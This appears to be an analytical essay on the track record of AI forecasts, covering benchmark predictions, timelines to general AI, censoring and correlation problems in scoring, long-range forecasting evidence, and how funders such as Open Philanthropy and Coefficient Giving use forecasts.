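Two of the longest questions, due to resolve on December 13, 2026, are about indexes that combine several image benchmarks. The community's median is 188 in Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Object Detection Performance Index* (2021) and 204 in Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020). In February 2023 the indexes stood at about 135 and 129. At their average pace since June 2021, they would reach only about 166 and 148 by the resolution date, so the community expected progress to speed up markedly.

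Individual forecasters have also done reasonably well on newer tests. *AI forecasting two years in* reviews one forecaster's July 2022 predictions for the best scores a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Progress was slightly slower than expected on MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast, and slightly faster on MMLU, where it fell at the 66th.

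In a larger check, the research organisation Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents with the actual state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
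| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Four of the five benchmark results were above the forecast, two of them only slightly. The biggest error was on revenue, which grew much faster than forecasters expected. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of this error. Epoch AI estimates that even with the right figure, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only about $19 billion.

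These respondents differed from a typical Metaculus crowd. The survey's organisers recruited most of them through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. If a group this optimistic about AI progress still slightly underestimated it on benchmarks, a more sceptical group might have underestimated it by more. Yet within the survey, those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

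Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, had the opposite bias from Prieto's crowd. She reported in a Planned Obsolescence post that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. The only benchmark she underestimated was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered.

Prieto was right not to assume that the bias would last. If someone had read his study in 2023 and then raised every later benchmark forecast and lowered every later forecast of economic impact, they would have done better on Cybench and OSWorld but worse on miniImageNet, SWE-bench Verified and, most of all, revenue.

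## How much can such records say about AI forecasts that reach decades ahead?

Most of the forecasts Prieto scored came due within three years and covered things like staff numbers, benchmark scores and paper counts. A forecast of general AI, a system that can match people across most kinds of work, may reach much further ahead, and it concerns a change nobody has seen before. Either difference could make a good record on the forecasts Prieto scored a poor guide to accuracy about general AI. Many forecasters now expect general AI much sooner than they did in 2020, which reduces the difference in time range, but the change would still be unprecedented.

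### How far ahead the forecasts now reach

In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast put general AI about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. By early 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By February 2026 it was 2033, but later that year it was November 8, 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

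That median is just under four years away, about twice the longest horizon Prieto could score in the AI tournament and within the range of some grant predictions. But a quarter of the probability lies beyond October 2036, and he had almost no forecasts to score at horizons that long.

Other forecasters still expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median AI expert gave an 80% chance that general AI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions, gave 2047. Definitions may explain part of the difference from Metaculus. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times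 the cost. But the Metaculus question also requires robotic skills, which should push its date later.

General AI is a different thing to forecast from a benchmark score, even if it is only a few years away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* illustrates this with Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for general AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards general AI. Two such forecasters could make the same benchmark forecasts, and so earn the same scores, while disagreeing by decades about when general AI will arrive. Prieto's tournament can show how well a crowd predicts benchmark results, but not how much of a real job a machine with a given result will be able to do.

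### Why early answers mislead

One way to check timeline forecasts is to collect "when will it happen" questions and see whether the events came sooner or later than people expected. Censoring distorts this check, because only events that have already happened have a date to compare, and those are disproportionately the early ones.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 40 events a 15% chance of happening within three years and a 50% chance of happening within ten. After three years, about six will have happened, all of them at least seven years before their median dates. Anyone who scored only those six would conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated the pace of change. Including the other 34 would correct that impression, but nobody knows yet when, or whether, they will happen.

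Charles Dillon ran into this problem in his 2021 analysis of Metaculus AI questions. He found 41 questions about when something would happen, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven events came early, and five of those came before the date by which the community had given them a 25% chance. A sample of quick resolutions would look much the same even if the forecasts were unbiased, so these results are not strong evidence that AI was moving faster than people expected.

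To get round this, Dillon took all 41 questions and checked how likely the community had thought each event was to happen by the time of his analysis.

| Chance the community gave | Questions | Already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

Even at the lowest probability in each of the top three rows, about six events should have happened, and only four did. The bottom row is hard to interpret, because "under 25%" could mean 1% or 20%. So the data that seemed to show forecasters expecting too little progress are, if anything, evidence that they expected too much. Dillon put little weight on this, partly because the sample was small and one of the unresolved questions in the top row perhaps should have resolved.

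Censoring also affects how people judge more recent forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. But AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). A miss of 28 years looks terrible, but if the forecast had been too early instead, nobody could have shown that until after 2054.

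A fairer test is the probability forecasters gave to the event happening by a fixed date. Todd gave it 7% by December 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, as late as summer 2026, top forecasters gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year. Censoring doesn't excuse these misses, because a forecast with a deadline can be scored at that deadline whether or not the event has happened. But both forecasts concern a single event, which people bring up because it was such a surprise.

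### Why many AI questions can amount to a few

Dillon also examined 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 or 18 would, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be only 2.5%.

The AI questions probably weren't independent, since a better training method can settle several of them at once and a slow year can delay them all. Dillon therefore treated 2.5% as a lower bound and the result as fairly weak evidence.

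A rough calculation, which isn't Dillon's, shows how much this could matter. If n questions all have the same correlation r with one another, their average carries about as much information as this number of independent questions:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, 41 questions are equivalent to about eight independent ones. The chance of 11 or fewer events then rises from 2.5% to roughly 18%, which is no longer very surprising.

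All of these questions had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days. Forecasts of general AI are even harder to treat as separate tests, because they all depend on the same history of AI progress. If a hundred people each give a date for general AI, all hundred forecasts will eventually be scored against the same outcome.

### What happened to older long-range forecasts?

Forecasts from several decades ago might seem to offer a way round the wait. Luke Muehlhauser looked for records of forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and commissioned a study of them, but found it hard to learn much from the results. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives several reasons:

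- Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that could pass IQ tests but do nothing else would count.
- Some were precise, but reliable figures for checking them no longer existed or disagreed with each other.
- Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so being right half the time could mean good calibration or terrible overconfidence.
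- There was usually no simple baseline to show whether the questions were hard.
- Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody had a concrete plan to check.

Metaculus avoids some of these problems by asking for probabilities and publishing resolution criteria. But it can do little about incentives on the longest questions, because someone who expects general AI in 2060 may have to wait more than thirty years for their forecast to be scored.

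The best long-range evidence comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to forecasters in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers at 5, 10 and 25 years in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and successful secessions.

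| | Proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Others' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in Brier score per year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Experts on proliferation did clearly better than everyone else. They also beat a baseline that always gave the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Experts on borders had no edge over the others, although both groups beat the same kind of baseline. (Change was rare, so these scores aren't comparable with Open Philanthropy's 0.217.)

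On both topics, accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead. Extending the horizon from 5 years to 25 raises the expected Brier score by about 0.04 for proliferation and 0.10 for borders. So forecasters can retain some skill at 25 years, but that depends on the topic, and being an expert doesn't guarantee it.

The proliferation result is fragile because only three countries changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and only four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 ones counted as experts. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. A proliferation expert could compare Pakistan with Iran or South Korea and judge which was closer to a bomb, but forecasters of general AI have no similar set of cases to compare.

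It is also harder to extend short-range AI forecasts into long-range ones. If the yearly risk of some event is f and stays the same, the chance that it happens within T years is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

A risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century. If the risk stays constant, someone who judges the yearly figure well can make a good long-range forecast. But the yearly chance of general AI could rise quickly as systems improve, so accuracy over the next year or two is a poor guide to accuracy over the next thirty.

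### Do accurate forecasters agree about the long run?

If accurate short-range forecasters mostly held one view of the distant future, that would be some reason to favour it. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast both near-term developments and threats to humanity by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

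Both groups had expected much less AI progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
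| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but all four concern AI systems over the same three years, so they are far from independent tests. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

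Participants' near-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views about long-run risk. The most accurate quarter didn't consistently give higher or lower chances of catastrophe than the least accurate quarter. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents' timelines were similarly unrelated to their accuracy.

Part of the explanation may be that the two sides don't disagree much about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people especially worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If both sides make similar forecasts for 2025, the results for 2025 can't show which side is right about 2100. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either side's mind.

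Skilled forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then, so Alexander calls the field a "forecasting anomaly". In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but AI had reached 94% by September. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by then. The errors are good evidence that test scores can rise faster than skilled people expect, but weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do most jobs, so they don't justify moving every AI forecast earlier by the same amount.

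### What can a funder do with these forecasts?

In the comments on Open Philanthropy's forum post about its forecasting record, someone asked how its predictions affected grants. Prieto wasn't sure and said he would defer to the people who made the decisions, but his impression was that predictions were "just one piece of evidence" they looked at.

In his slides, Prieto says that some colleagues didn't find predictions valuable because they were disconnected from decisions. He adds that the questions easiest to score rigorously are often not the most relevant. He suggests that investigators should perhaps spend less time on predictions about individual grants and more on "broad, strategy-level questions".

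Accurate forecasts also may not lead to good decisions when scores ignore how important each question is. Metaculus partly addresses this by giving more points for popular questions, and prediction markets do so by attracting more money to some questions than others. Both methods need many forecasters, but each of Open Philanthropy's questions had only one. Prieto worried that investigators would put no more effort into an important prediction than a minor one, because they would lose the same number of points for a mistake on either.

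AI timelines matter for strategy, but forecasts of them are hard to score. Suppose a ten-year research programme starts in December 2026 and is worthless if general AI arrives before it finishes. Under the Metaculus forecast, the programme has about a 25% chance of finishing in time. The expert panel gave general AI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, assuming it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance by 2039. Since the programme would end in 2036, it would have at least an 80% chance of finishing in time.

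These numbers lead to very different decisions. To match a quick grant that costs the same and is certain to finish in time, the ten-year programme would need to be worth four times as much if the Metaculus forecast is right, but 1.25 times as much or less if the panel's is. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts use different definitions of general AI, and no existing track record can show which deserves more trust. One reasonable inference, which is not Prieto's view, is to give both substantial weight. Weighting them equally would give the programme slightly better than even odds of finishing in time. A funder could then support some work that produces results quickly and some that takes longer, and change the balance as new evidence comes in.

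### Is forecasting worth funding?

On February 25, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It had planned to award $8–10 million in that round, and said it would still assess the applications but expected to fund fewer projects. The fund closed on March 30, though key forecasting grants continue through other funds. Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in that update or on its page about the fund.

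The fund argued that forecasting helps people learn from their mistakes because they can check explicit probabilities later, unlike intuition or vague language. Coefficient Giving thought this was especially useful for risks from AI and biotechnology, where bad judgment could be disastrous.

Critics of forecasting grants, including some successful forecasters, reply that years of generous funding should have produced clear examples of better decisions by now. They think funders started with a tool they like and then looked for problems to solve with it. Forecasting is also fun and competitive, so it can feel productive when it isn't. Defenders say forecasts have influenced important decisions, but many of the details are confidential and the benefits are spread widely, as they are with think-tank research. They also point out that people already choose careers and grants based on AI timelines,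 so those timelines are worth examining carefully.

The critics are right that accuracy alone doesn't justify the cost. Prieto's account partly supports them, since even a funder that scored its predictions had trouble connecting them to its decisions. But a funder that stopped making explicit timeline forecasts would still have to choose between five-year and ten-year programmes, and that choice would depend on a guess about when general AI will arrive.

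The fund was looking for forecasts that were relevant as well as accurate. Coefficient Giving argued that forecasts of a particular policy's effects are often more useful than a single probability for a major event. For AI, that might mean asking how a safety programme's results would change if its funding doubled, and not only when general AI will arrive.

AI could make such forecasts much cheaper. According to Alexander, AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and, like people, they have underestimated AI progress.
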